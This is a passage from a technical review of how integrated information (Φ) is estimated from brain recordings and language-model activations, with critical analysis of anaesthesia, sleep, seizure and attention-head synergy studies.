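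To fill the table, the analyst counts how often one state follows another and divides by the number of times the first state occurs. If a state occurs 20 times and a particular state follows it 5 times, the entry is 0.25. One person's scan supplied only 244 transitions for a table of 1,024 entries, and Nemirovsky and colleagues found that the resulting values of Φ were spurious. They therefore joined the recordings of different people end to end, which gave them about 130 samples per state but meant that the table described a mixture of brains.

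Some states may never occur. Their rows are empty, and the analyst has to decide what the system would have done. Even leaving the row as zeros is a decision, because PyPhi would interpret it as every unit switching off. Rare states cause a similar problem. Because the theory weights all states equally, the probability that state x preceded the present state x′ is

p(x | x′) = p(x′ | x) / Σ p(x′ | y),

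where the sum runs over every possible previous state y. A row estimated from three transitions therefore counts as much as one estimated from three thousand.

### From the table to Φ

Leung and colleagues explain the algorithm of version 3.0 with two channels, A and B. The algorithm first measures how much the present state of A constrains the next state of A, of B, and of the two together. To do this, it replaces connections with random noise and calculates how far the predicted probabilities move. In their example, with A off, the value is 0.063 for the next state of A, and 0.019 for both B and the pair. The algorithm keeps the largest value, does the same for the past, and takes the smaller of the past and future values as the φ of A.

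It repeats this for every set of units (15 sets for four channels). Finally, it cuts the system's connections in one direction at a time, recalculates everything, and takes the cut that makes the least difference. The size of that difference is Φ. A purely feedforward system has a Φ of zero, because cutting connections that don't exist changes nothing. Version 4.0 instead adds up φ values, so Onoda's numbers are not on the same scale as those of the other two studies.

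### What the table assumes

PyPhi uses the probability that each unit will be on next, given the present state of all units. These probabilities fully describe the system only if the units' next states are independent of each other given the present state. The parity-preserving system from the earlier sections breaks this condition, so its unit-by-unit table contains only 0.5s and loses the system's 1 bit of information. To check their data, Nemirovsky and colleagues converted their transition table to this form and back. The result differed from the original, so PyPhi had analysed a system with different transitions from the ones they recorded.

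The table also assumes that the present state contains everything relevant about the past. Thresholding can violate this assumption even if the original signal satisfies it. For example, suppose a Gaussian signal keeps 0.8 of its previous value at each step and adds fresh noise, so its next value depends on the past only through its present value. If the signal counts as on when it is above its mean, a signal that is on now will still be on at the next step with probability 0.80. But the probability is 0.82 if it was also on one step earlier and 0.68 if it was off, because a signal that has just crossed the threshold is probably still close to it.

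Nemirovsky and colleagues tested for memory by taking the most common sequence of three states and checking whether the first state helped predict the third. Testing one sequence can miss memory in others, and memory should be expected in slow blood-flow signals, especially since they had filtered out all changes faster than a ten-second cycle.

The last assumption is that observed transitions can stand in for interventions, which the theory uses to define its probabilities. Interventions are easy in a simulation. *The integrated information Φ of an integrate and fire network*, for example, starts a system of three logic gates once from each of its eight states. Nobody can do this to a living brain, so all three studies use the transitions that happened to occur. Leung and colleagues illustrate the risk with two flies that receive identical stimulation. Activity in one fly's brain may predict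 activity in the other's, so a table built from observation could give a positive Φ for the pair. Stimulating one fly at a time would show that they are two separate systems.

### Anaesthesia in people and flies

Nemirovsky and colleagues scanned each volunteer awake, mildly sedated, deeply sedated and during recovery. They divided the cortex into 11 networks of five regions each and averaged Φ over the states that occurred. In the frontoparietal and dorsal attention networks, which support attention and other higher functions, Φ was lowest in deep sedation and rose again in recovery. Most of the other networks showed no consistent change. Φ was highest in the network that controls the mouth, but there it did not follow the level of sedation.

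The standard errors that Nemirovsky and colleagues used for Φ are too small. They computed Φ 17 times, leaving out a different person each time, and took the standard deviation of the results as the standard error. Any two of these calculations share 15 of their 16 people, so the results barely differ. For a quantity that behaves like an average, the correct standard error is about 3.9 times as large. Some of the reported differences would probably not be statistically significant after that correction.

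They also compared Φ with simpler measures. Causal density followed the level of sedation in four networks, including the two where Φ did, and the average correlation between regions followed it in ten of the 11. They prefer Φ to correlation partly because they expect only some networks to matter for consciousness. This expectation is reasonable, but relying on it means the results can't independently show which networks matter.

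Another of their arguments for Φ is that it dropped sharply when they shuffled the time points, while decoder-based Φ (Φ*) hardly changed. Shuffling also destroys each region's own memory, so the drop in Φ is not evidence of integration. They suggest that Φ* hardly changed because shuffling leaves the probabilities of the states mostly unchanged. But Φ* depends on which state follows which, and it can't exceed the time-delayed mutual information, which shuffling removes apart from sampling bias. Their values of Φ* may therefore contain an error or a large bias, and the comparison is weak evidence about which measure is better.

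Leung and colleagues had far better time resolution. They recorded 15 channels across each fly's brain and computed Φ for all 1,365 sets of four. Averaged over these sets, Φ was lower under isoflurane in 12 of the 13 flies (p = 0.013, one-tailed), and time steps of 2 and 6 milliseconds gave the same trend. But isoflurane always came second, so the comparison can't separate its effect from any drift during the experiment.

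Positive Φ in waking flies is doubtful evidence for their further claim that there is feedback throughout a brain that many researchers consider largely feedforward. Each state occurred about 140 times per segment, so a probability near one half can be estimated only to within about 0.04, even if the samples are independent. Chance differences of that size can look like influence in both directions. Neighbouring channels also shared an electrode, which alone can create apparent links.

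The drop in Φ under isoflurane may not reflect integration between channels either. The φ values of single channels fell by the largest proportion and distinguished waking from anaesthesia about as well as Φ did. Leung and colleagues suggest that these values may reflect a channel's connection to itself. Using all 15 φ values together instead of Φ raised classification accuracy by about 9 percentage points within the same fly, but gave no clear advantage when the classifier was tested on a fly left out of its training data.

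### Sleep in mice and rats

Onoda argued that spikes suit the theory better than voltages or blood flow, which mix the activity of many cells. In recordings from the visual cortex of 19 mice, Φ was highest with windows of 40 to 50 milliseconds. With 50-millisecond windows, Φ was lower in NREM sleep, when dreams are less frequent, than in waking (p = 0.03). Grouping the neurons at random instead of by layer gave a similar result. Φ was near zero after shuffling, so sampling error explains little of its original size with this much data.

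Firing rates explain more of the difference in Φ between NREM sleep and waking. Neurons fired less in NREM sleep, and when Onoda deleted spikes at random to equalise the rates, the difference was no longer significant. In REM sleep, when people have vivid dreams, Φ remained below its waking level (p = 0.006). This fits poorly with the theory's prediction that Φ is high whenever there is experience.

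Recordings from the frontal cortex of 11 rats fit the theory better, but only at some timescales. With windows shorter than 100 milliseconds, Φ was higher in NREM sleep than in waking. With windows of 200 to 300 milliseconds, it was higher in waking. Waking Φ kept rising up to 300 milliseconds, the longest window Onoda tried, so it had no peak that could identify the brain's own timescale. At windows around 260 milliseconds, Φ was clearly lower in NREM than in REM sleep, even with equal firing rates (p = 0.004). The difference between NREM and waking was marginal (p = 0.049 before correction for multiple comparisons).

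Onoda relates the peak in the visual cortex to the roughly 30 milliseconds over which rodents integrate visual stimuli, and the longer timescale in the frontal cortex to its higher place in the cortical hierarchy. A simpler explanation is the number of recorded neurons. A unit is on if any of its neurons fires, so with long windows it is nearly always on and carries little information. If neurons fire independently once per second on average, half of all 35-millisecond windows contain a spike when a unit has 20 neurons. When it has 10, the windows must be 69 milliseconds long for half of them to contain a spike. The recordings from mouse visual cortex had about 19 neurons per unit and those from rat frontal cortex about 10, so the best window could be longer in rats even if both areas worked at the same speed. Repeating the analysis with equal numbers of neurons and equal firing rates would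 help decide between the explanations.

In NREM sleep, neurons fall silent together for periods that averaged 175 milliseconds in the mice, and Φ dropped sharply during these periods. The algorithm assigns one fixed value of Φ to each state in a given condition. During a silence the system is mostly in the state with every unit off, so the drop mainly reflects the low Φ assigned to that state in NREM sleep.

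### Simple measures against exact Φ

Even if the full calculation is limited to a handful of units, a simpler measure might follow it closely enough to be useful. Nilsen and colleagues tested this on 2,032 random networks of three to six binary units, for which PyPhi can exactly calculate Φ as defined in version 3.0 of the theory. A unit switched on when its excitatory inputs exceeded its inhibitory ones, and the networks had no noise.

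They first tested two shortcuts within the algorithm. One considers only the cuts that isolate a single unit from the rest of the system, and the other assumes that a cut never creates new components. Both gave values that correlated with exact Φ at more than 0.996, but both save little time and still require the complete transition table.

The measures that need less information did worse. The table gives rank correlations with the highest Φ each network reached in any state. Nilsen and colleagues repeated the comparison without the networks whose highest Φ was exactly 0 or 1, which were mostly feedforward networks and simple loops.

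| Measure | All networks | Without values of 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states the network can reach | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Decoder-based Φ (Φ*) | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Lempel–Ziv complexity | 0.72 | 0.62 |

Lempel–Ziv complexity measures how poorly a recording compresses. Stochastic interaction correlated with exact Φ at less than 0.54 across all networks. For most of the measures, a low value usually meant a low Φ, but a high value could occur with either a low or a high Φ. Φ* was also high for a cluster of networks with low Φ. One likely reason is that it cuts links in both directions at once, so it counts one-way influence as integration.

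These conditions were more favourable than a brain recording, because Nilsen and colleagues restarted every network from each of its possible states and so had data for the whole table. Even then, the measures computed from time series could only rank networks by their highest Φ, since none gives a value for a particular state. Compared state by state, Φ from the theory's earlier version had a rank correlation of only 0.62 with the Φ of version 3.0, so it was not a close substitute either.

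### Proxy or approximation?

Barrett and Seth noted in 2011 that the theory's Φ applied only to discrete systems without memory, which are "unusual in biology". Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, developed this into an objection to the theory itself, which Barrett and colleagues restated in 2026. The theory requires a search over every way of describing a piece of matter as units with states and time steps, and selects the description with the most integrated information. Under some descriptions the system has memory, so the probability of the next state given only the present one depends on how likely each earlier state is. In the thresholded signal above, the probability of staying on is 0.80 if earlier states occur at their natural frequencies, but 0.75 if both are equally likely. Without a rule for choosing between such values,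 the search has no defined result.

Treating all past histories as equally likely would provide a rule, but Barrett and colleagues reply that the answer does not always converge as the histories get longer. For a random walk, for example, it does not. They think the only solution may be to rebuild the theory to use only the present state. A defender could instead restrict the search to descriptions without memory, but that would need a justification within the theory and would exclude the usual ways of modelling a brain.

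The theory's prior is undefined for continuous quantities without fixed limits, such as an unbounded voltage, because no distribution makes all their values equally likely. Dividing the voltage into levels avoids this problem, but nobody has shown that Φ stays finite as the levels become finer.

Barrett and colleagues define an approximation as having a well-defined target and a known limit on the error, and therefore call every quantity computed from brain data so far a proxy. They cite *IIT, half masked and half disfigured* (Tononi and colleagues, 2022) as an example of the opposing claim, that researchers can successfully apply approximations of Φ to experimental data. People who work with the theory use "approximation" in different ways. Nilsen and colleagues, who include one of PyPhi's developers, reserve it for the shortcuts within the algorithm and call the simpler measures heuristics.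 Leung and colleagues call their set of φ values an approximation of the structure that the theory defines.

The proponents' word is justified for small networks with a known transition table, because researchers can check a shortcut against the exact value, and the Φ of any subset of units sets a lower limit on the maximum that the theory defines. Even for these networks, the definition in version 3.0 can allow several values of Φ for the same system, a problem that *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory* addresses. For brains, the evidence supports Barrett and colleagues, because a correlation of 0.70 in noiseless networks of up to six units sets no limit on the error in a network of billions of neurons.

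But their definition is stricter than their own examples. They accept estimates of transfer entropy as approximations because the estimates converge on the true value as the data grow, which doesn't require a known limit on the error in any particular recording. By that standard, the three PyPhi studies approximate the Φ of a small model with binary units and no memory, provided the signals are stationary and visit every state. The counted transitions then converge on fixed probabilities, which define the model. How the model's Φ relates to the brain's is unknown, and a longer recording would not help to answer that.

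## What have the estimates found in human brains?

If consciousness depends on integrated information, estimates of integrated information should fall when people lose consciousness and rise when they regain it. The four studies in the table below tested this with time-series measures instead of the theory's own algorithm. *Estimating the Integrated Information Measure Phi from High-Density Electroencephalography* (Kim, Hudetz and colleagues, 2018) analysed scalp recordings (EEG) of volunteers under anaesthesia. *Integrated information in the EEG of preterm infants* (Isler, Stark and colleagues, 2018) compared waking and sleep in babies born early. *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* (Luppi, Mediano and colleagues, 2024) used functional MRI of volunteers under propofol and of patients with severe brain injuries. *Consciousness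 transitions during epilepsy seizures through the lens of integrated information theory* (Baglivo, Campora and colleagues, 2024) used recordings from electrodes inside the brains of people with epilepsy.

| | Kim and colleagues | Isler and colleagues | Luppi and colleagues, 2024 | Baglivo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19 volunteers | 105 infants | 15 volunteers, 22 patients | 6 patients, 26 seizures |
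| Units per estimate | 8 EEG channels | 12 EEG channels | 2 brain regions | 6 electrode contacts |
| Data per estimate | 6 seconds | at least 40 seconds | 8 or 10 minutes | 1 second |
| Measure | stochastic interaction (Φ_SI) | whole-minus-sum Φ | whole-minus-sum Φ and revised Φ | whole-minus-sum Φ |
| Partition | lowest bipartition | chosen by Barrett and Seth's software | only one possible | lowest after normalisation |
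| Lag | not stated | 4 to 6,000 ms | not stated | 250 ms |
| Correction for chance | shuffled copies subtracted | none reported | none reported | none reported |

None of these studies can distinguish a link between two brain areas from an input that both receive.

### EEG under anaesthesia

In Kim and colleagues' study, ten volunteers received ketamine, and nine received propofol followed by isoflurane. The team split the EEG into five frequency bands, drew 600 random sets of eight channels from the 96 usable ones, and averaged Φ over the sets.

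Kim and colleagues call their measure Φ_AR, but their printed formula uses only the prediction errors, so it is stochastic interaction. It therefore counts correlated noise as integration, including any correlation that volume conduction creates. They subtracted the median score of 20 shuffled copies of the recording and suggest that this reduces the problem. But shuffling removes correlation between channels whatever its source, so subtracting the shuffled score doesn't remove the part due to volume conduction.

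When the volunteers stopped responding, Φ fell in the alpha band (8–13 Hz) with both drug regimens, as the theory predicts. Contrary to the theory, it rose in the delta, theta and gamma bands. Five of the nine volunteers on isoflurane reached a deeper state in which bursts of strong activity alternate with near silence. Φ was close to zero during the silences, but during the bursts it was as high as in waking or higher, even though the volunteers were still deeply anaesthetised. Kim and colleagues conclude that Φ alone can't distinguish all the states.

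They also argue that the near-zero values during the silences show that volume conduction had little effect. This doesn't follow, because when the brain is nearly silent, each electrode records mostly its own noise and there is little brain activity for volume conduction to mix. It could still affect the estimates in every other state.

The alpha result has some support from a 2023 study by Dong and colleagues, which Baglivo and colleagues cite. In that study, alpha-band Φ also decreased as sedation deepened. However, the theory gives no reason to focus on alpha, so reporting only this band would make the evidence look much more consistent than it is.

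### The lag in infant sleep

Isler and colleagues computed Φ at 21 lags, which shows how much the choice of lag matters in real recordings. They expected Φ to increase with age and to be highest in waking, lower in active sleep (the infant counterpart of REM sleep) and lowest in quiet sleep.

| Lag | Average Φ during sleep | Correlation with age | Comparison of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | negative | 0.67 | no significant differences |
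| about 200 to 500 ms | negative up to about 400 ms | positive up to about 300 ms | higher in quiet than in active sleep |
| 1,000 ms | positive | −0.02 | waking 0.16, active sleep 0.10, quiet sleep 0.06 |

The two predictions thus held at different lags. Φ varied with the infant's age but not state at 100 milliseconds, and with state but not age at one second. The reversal between the sleep states was significant in only one of the trial's two treatment groups, but at 500 milliseconds it remained significant after correction for the number of lags tested. The waking values are the least certain because only 15 infants had at least three minutes of usable waking data.

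Redundancy could explain the age effect at short lags. Φ was negative there, so the channels shared more information than they integrated, and an increase towards zero may only mean that their signals became less alike. Other results from the same trial, which tested a programme to encourage emotional contact between mothers and babies, fit this explanation. Babies in the programme had shown lower coherence between frontal channels in earlier analyses, and their Φ at 100 milliseconds rose faster with age, by about 0.03 per week compared with 0.01 in the other group.

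Short recordings could explain some of the positive values at long lags. When the lag exceeds the signals' memory, the first-order bias for independent channels is k(n − k)/N multiplied by (1 + φ²)/(1 − φ²), the same memory factor as before. For 12 channels split evenly, 40 seconds of data at 250 samples per second, and a memory φ of 0.97 per sample (correlations halve in about 90 milliseconds), the bias is 0.12 nats, about as large as the reported values. But if activity is slower in quiet sleep, as it is in adults, the bias should be largest there, so it would not explain why Φ was lowest in that state.

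### Epileptic seizures

Baglivo and colleagues report the largest effect. Two epilepsy specialists rated the loss of consciousness in each seizure from 0 to 9. The change in Φ at the start of the seizure correlated with this rating at 0.78 for contacts outside the region where the seizure began, and at 0.46 for contacts inside it. The change in signal power had a correlation of only 0.37 (p = 0.08), so they conclude that power alone does not explain the change in Φ.

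The data are too limited to support a correlation this high with much confidence. The 26 seizures came from six people, and each person's seizures started in the same place and spread in the same way, so they are not 26 independent observations. Each estimate used one second of signal, filtered to 4–20 Hz. A signal 16 Hz wide contains only about 32 independent values per second, far fewer than the 200 samples. Baglivo and colleagues also compared the lowest Φ in the first second of the seizure with an average from ten minutes earlier, which exaggerates any fall.

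The data also don't rule out power as a major cause. Even if we treat the seizures as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the power correlation (−0.02 to 0.66) overlaps the interval for Φ (0.56 to 0.90). A better test would check whether Φ still predicts the rating with power held constant.

Baglivo and colleagues attribute the fall in Φ to a loss of specialisation. In seizures with profound loss of consciousness, signals outside the region where the seizure started became less clearly divided into groups. Signals that become more alike increase double redundancy, which lowers whole-minus-sum Φ even if the areas still influence each other. Baglivo and colleagues did not compute revised Φ, so their results can't show whether integration fell too.

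### What adding back redundancy changes

Luppi and colleagues computed both measures on the same scans in 2024. They divided the brain into 454 regions and estimated Φ for each of the 102,831 pairs. Working with pairs avoids the partition search, because a pair can be divided in only one way, but it misses any information that three or more regions carry jointly.

The researchers compared patients with awake volunteers, anaesthesia with waking, and anaesthesia with recovery. A connection counted only if it changed in the same direction in all three comparisons. This helps exclude effects specific to propofol or to brain injury, but the comparisons are not independent, because two of them use the same anaesthetised scans. The article gives the number of volunteers as 15 in one place and 16 in another. Some of the patients were minimally conscious, meaning they showed signs of awareness.

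Revised Φ fell mainly between regions of the default mode network, a set of areas that includes the precuneus and the medial prefrontal cortex. It rose at other connections, especially in the lateral prefrontal cortex. The decreases persisted when Luppi and colleagues changed how they divided the brain into regions or the statistical threshold they used, but the increases did not. The F-scores of the changed connections summed to −25.37, so decreases outweighed increases overall, but only by a small amount if each connection needed a score of at least 9 to count.

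Whole-minus-sum Φ showed the opposite pattern, with only increases common to the three comparisons. Luppi and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that revised Φ is empirically valid.

However, if revised Φ falls at a connection where whole-minus-sum Φ does not, a fall in the lagged correlation between the two regions might account for the whole decrease. Revised Φ is whole-minus-sum Φ plus double redundancy, so double redundancy must have fallen by at least as much as revised Φ. A region's slow fMRI signal usually predicts its own future better than another region's. Under the minimum rule, which Luppi and colleagues used, double redundancy is therefore usually the information that one region's past carries about the other's future. For Gaussian signals, this information depends only on the lagged correlation between the regions.

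Two models from the earlier sections show what could cause such a fall: the coupled pair with independent noise, and the unconnected pair with a memory of 0.8 and shared noise. Values are in nats.

| What changes | Whole-minus-sum Φ | Revised Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling weakens from 0.45 to 0.40 | rises from −0.018 to 0.086 | falls from 0.406 to 0.298 |
| Noise correlation of unconnected units falls from 0.6 to 0.3 | stays at 0 | falls from 0.131 to 0.030 |

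In both models, revised Φ falls and whole-minus-sum Φ doesn't, but integration is lost only when coupling weakens. Luppi and colleagues removed signals from white matter, cerebrospinal fluid and head movement. They kept the signal common to the whole brain because it may carry information about consciousness. Shared fluctuations could therefore contribute to revised Φ.

The reasoning also risks being circular. If a measure is judged valid because it falls when people lose consciousness, the same fall can't also be evidence that integration decreases. The group had an independent reason to prefer revised Φ, since whole-minus-sum Φ subtracts double redundancy once too often. That flaw makes the older measure wrong, but it doesn't establish that revised Φ measures integration in these scans.

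### The synergistic core and workspace

In the same article, Luppi and colleagues propose a map of where the brain integrates information. From scans of 100 healthy people, they calculated synergy and redundancy for every pair of regions. They ranked the regions by total synergy with all others and again by total redundancy, then subtracted one rank from the other. They call the regions with the highest relative synergy the synergistic core. These regions lie mostly in prefrontal and parietal areas that support complex thought.

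The group identifies this core with the workspace of another theory of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a central network receives it and makes it available to the rest of the brain. Luppi and colleagues divide the core into gateways, which gather information, and broadcasters, which distribute it. They use the participation coefficient, which measures how evenly a region's links are spread over the brain's networks:

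P = 1 − Σ (κₛ / k)²,

where k is the total strength of the region's links and κₛ is the strength of those to network s. A region linked to only one network scores 0, and one linked equally to all eight networks scores 0.875. Gateways rank higher on this coefficient for synergy than for redundancy, and broadcasters rank higher for redundancy. The gateways lie mainly in the default mode network and the broadcasters in the executive control network. All the regions where revised Φ consistently fell were gateways, so Luppi and colleagues suggest that unconsciousness involves a breakdown at the entrances to the workspace.

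The map depends heavily on the formula for synergy. The formula printed in the paper is the Gaussian rule for integrated synergy (ψ), which gives two unconnected units with a memory of 0.8 and independent noise more synergy than the coupled pair. The unconnected units also have no double redundancy. An area with a long memory and weak connections to the rest of the brain could therefore rank as part of the core.

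Luppi and colleagues point out that other researchers found a similar layout by decomposing entropy instead of mutual information, which makes it less likely that the core comes entirely from this formula. The names "gateway" and "broadcaster" are still interpretations, because neither synergy nor redundancy shows the direction in which information travels.

### The effect with other anaesthetics

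Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown*, repeated the pairwise analysis with 15 volunteers under a different drug, sevoflurane. Revised Φ, averaged over all pairs of regions, fell under anaesthesia, fell further at higher doses, and rose again on recovery. It also fell in macaques, marmosets and mice under every drug tested except the combination of medetomidine and isoflurane in mice.

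The overall decrease therefore looks reproducible, but its location looks less consistent. In the later article, decreases were most frequent in visual and somatomotor areas, whereas the decreases common to propofol and brain injury in 2024 were in the default mode network. The later article also reports decreases in that network and describes the two results as compatible. Still, the new pattern gives less support to the idea that unconsciousness specifically affects the gateways.

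This study also checked for sampling bias by subtracting the values from surrogates that kept the correlations at a single moment but had no relationship between past and future. The results hardly changed. Without that relationship, however, the surrogates don't reproduce the bias of slow signals. They also don't test for shared input.

An experiment with macaques addresses the separate concern that revised Φ might respond to the drug itself instead of to unconsciousness. Electrical stimulation of the central thalamus woke the animals while they were still receiving propofol, and revised Φ rose. Stimulating a nearby control site at high intensity did not wake them and had no significant effect on revised Φ. At low intensity, however, stimulating the control site raised revised Φ slightly without waking them.

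Across all conditions, a model with four predictors explained 57% of the variation in the macaques' arousal. Revised Φ accounted for 51% of this explained variation, or about 29% of the total, more than whole-minus-sum Φ, causal density or net information flow did. The comparison did not include ordinary correlation or signal diversity.

### Do simpler quantities explain the differences?

Every Gaussian estimate of Φ is calculated from correlations at a single moment and at one lag. For a pair of regions, it depends on only five numbers: the correlation between the regions at the same moment, each region's correlation with its own past, and each region's correlation with the other's past. The estimate therefore can't contain information that these correlations lack. It could still combine them in a more useful way, but a study would have to compare it with the five numbers to show this.

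The EEG results give little reason to prefer Φ over simpler measures. Kim and colleagues found that Φ tended to rise and fall with signal power and connectivity in the same frequency band. The match was not exact, since under propofol the relative power of the gamma band fell while its Φ rose. In the alpha band, average Φ was lower in states where the network split into more modules (a correlation of −0.87), so counting modules would have ranked the states in much the same way.

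Down, Huntley and colleagues (2026) report in *Synergistic and redundant information dynamics are modulated by Alzheimer’s disease* that synergy and redundancy both vary with Alzheimer's disease and cognitive impairment in people who are awake. Changes in synergy and redundancy are therefore not specific to unconsciousness either.

Signal diversity is another candidate, and it requires no partition or definition of redundancy. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Consciousness using Hierarchical Integration, Organised Complexity and Metastability* (2025) cites 2015 work by Schartner and colleagues showing that the complexity of spontaneous EEG decreases under propofol. Baglivo and colleagues cite similar results in epilepsy for permutation entropy, which measures how much the order of high and low values in a signal varies. Permutation entropy fell during seizures, and the drop was related to changes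 in awareness.

### Measuring the response to a pulse

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) also measures diversity, but in the brain's response to a magnetic pulse. The pulse passes through the skull and activates a patch of cortex, and EEG records the response. Casali and colleagues, including Tononi, introduced the index in 2013. They reduced the response to a pattern of active and inactive locations over time and measured how poorly the pattern compresses.

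A high PCI requires activity that spreads and also differs from place to place. PCI is low when the response stays in one place or spreads everywhere in the same form, because the resulting pattern is simple or repetitive and compresses well. Barrett and colleagues report that in unconscious people the response stays near the stimulated site and looks much the same at different electrodes. PCI is reliably lower in deep sleep and anaesthesia than in waking, and doctors use it to assess patients with brain injuries.

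PCI avoids some of the main faults of passive recording. Researchers know when and where each pulse disturbs the brain, and averaging over many pulses removes activity unrelated to them, including most common input. However, volume conduction still mixes the signals at the scalp, and the response may depend on which site is stimulated.

Barrett and colleagues consider the PCI results encouraging for integrated information theory and its axioms of information and integration. But the results don't clearly favour it over its rivals, because global neuronal workspace theory, as Luppi and colleagues note, also holds that consciousness requires widespread integration among specialised areas. The success of PCI also doesn't validate the estimates of Φ, because PCI doesn't compare a whole with its parts. A direct test would measure PCI and estimate Φ in the same people, which none of the studies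 described here did.

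## What do the estimates show in artificial neural networks?

Artificial neural networks avoid some of the problems of brain recordings. An analyst can read every internal value exactly, repeat a run, switch off any part, and start the network in any state. But the analyst still has to decide what counts as a unit and as a moment, and there are more options in a network than in a brain.

### Units, time and variation

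Large language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most are transformers, which hold a vector, or list of numbers, for each token and update it in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block that processes each token separately. Every head adds its output to the token's vector, so later layers receive the running sum of earlier layers' outputs, called the residual stream. In mixture-of-experts models, the per-token block consists of many modules called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them.

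The units could be single activations, attention heads, experts or combinations of many activations. A time step could be a layer, a token, or one update of a recurrent network, whose units feed back to each other. Information flows only forwards if each time step is a layer, but there is feedback if each step is a token, because each token the model produces becomes part of its next input.

The analyst also needs a source of variation, because mutual information is zero when nothing varies. A trained network computes the same internal values every time it receives the same input, so variation has to come from different texts, random choices of the next token, or noise and interventions that the analyst adds.

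Four studies took different approaches. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) measured synergy between attention heads. *Can "Consciousness" Be Observed from Large Language Model (LLM) Internal States?* (Li, 2025) applied integrated information theory's own algorithm to a model's internal vectors. *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs* (Akbari, Sameti and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to increase a quantity from the theory. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculated what experiments can establish about integrated information in very small networks.

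| | Units | One time step | Source of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | attention heads or experts | one generated token | text generated from 60 prompts |
| Li | 4 combinations of a layer's values | one token of a written answer | answers written by people |
| Akbari and colleagues | 4 or 5 combinations of the model's values | one generated token | text generated during training |
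| He and colleagues | 4 or 5 binary units | one update | built-in noise and chosen starting states |

### A synergistic core in language models

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues followed the method that Luppi and colleagues used to map the brain's synergistic core. They wrote ten prompts in each of six categories, from correcting grammar to describing social situations, and had each model generate 100 tokens in reply to each prompt. At every token they recorded the length (L2 norm) of each head's output vector, giving one series of 100 numbers per head for each prompt.

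They then applied integrated information decomposition (ΦID) to every pair of heads, using the Syn→Syn term to measure synergy and double redundancy to measure redundancy. For each head, they averaged both terms over the prompts and all of its partners. They then ranked the heads by relative synergy, as in the brain study.

Attention heads in the middle layers ranked as mostly synergistic, and those in the early and late layers as mostly redundant. The pattern appeared in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, and in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where the units were experts rather than heads. The curves plot relative ranks, rescaled from 0 to 1 in each model, so they don't show the amount of synergy. When the team treated the pairwise values as network links, the synergy network had higher global efficiency and the redundancy network had higher modularity, as in the human brain.

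To test whether training creates the pattern, they analysed copies of one model, Pythia-1B, saved at different stages of training. The earliest copies had no synergistic middle, which formed gradually as training continued. This is good evidence that the transformer design alone doesn't produce the pattern, although it comes from a single model. But a barely trained model also generates meaningless text, so the heads' input changed along with the heads. Running all the copies on the same text would separate the two effects.

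### What else could produce the pattern?

All the heads in a layer take input from the same residual stream, and every head in the model responds to the same text. The pattern could therefore reflect how similarly the heads respond, even if they never influence each other.

Suppose that at every step, two unconnected heads each keep 0.8 of their previous activity and add a Gaussian response to the text. This is the unconnected pair with shared noise from the earlier sections. With the minimum rule for redundancy, the two terms depend only on the correlation between the heads' responses. Values are in nats.

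| Correlation between responses | Syn→Syn | Double redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.022 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.992 | 0.030 |
| 0.6 | 0.891 | 0.131 |
| 0.9 | 0.656 | 0.365 |

The pair appears more synergistic when the heads' responses are less similar, although no information passes between the heads at any correlation. The estimate also depends on how much of their previous value the heads keep. If uncorrelated heads keep 0.5 of it instead of 0.8, Syn→Syn falls from 1.022 to 0.288 nats. If the middle layers appear synergistic, that might therefore mean only that their heads respond to more varied features of the text, or to features that last longer. Training could produce either change.

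It is unclear whether the study used the minimum rule. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give Williams and Beer's formula for redundancy, but *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes the same analysis as using the minimum rule. Rosas is an author of both papers. The difference matters little here, because both formulas can count equal amounts of unrelated information as shared.

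A lag of one token also misses the most direct route between heads. A head in layer 5 affects heads in layer 6 while the model is processing the same token, so this influence appears in the data only as a correlation at a single moment, as it does when the coupled pair is recorded too slowly. Between one token and the next, a head can affect heads in higher layers directly, because they use the vectors of earlier tokens, but it can affect heads in its own layer or lower ones only by changing which token the model produces. The pairwise analysis does not use the transformer's wiring, although it is fully known.

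Measuring heads in pairs also misses information that only three or more heads carry together. For example, a future value could depend on whether an odd number of three heads are active without any two of them carrying information about it. Riedl and Rosas accordingly describe the finding as one about the density of pairwise synergy.

Each series is also short, with only 99 transitions from a 100-token reply. For a pair of white-noise signals, that length would produce about 0.02 nats of false information on average. Averaging over 60 prompts doesn't remove this bias, and most of it tends to appear as synergy. The bias could still affect the ranking even though all the series are equally long, because it also depends on the signals' memory. The study reports no correction for it.

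Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that vector length is a crude measure of activity. Two heads can output vectors of the same length with entirely different content. In the models where they analysed heads, they also left out the blocks that process each token separately, which contain a large share of the parameters.

### What the ablations establish

The study's interventions provide stronger evidence that the ranking identifies something important. The team switched off heads one by one, starting with the most synergistic, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. To keep early differences from compounding, they gave the altered model the text the intact model had written. In all four models tested, switching heads off in this order changed the output more than doing so in random order.

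They also added noise to the parameters of a quarter of the heads or experts and tested the models on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise affected the most synergistic quarter and least when it affected the most redundant quarter.

These experiments show that highly ranked heads matter more to the output, but not that synergy is the reason, because a head's rank also varies with its depth. The most synergistic heads are mainly in the middle layers, whereas randomly chosen heads come from the whole model. Comparing high- and low-ranked heads within the same layer would remove this difference, but the study doesn't include such a comparison.

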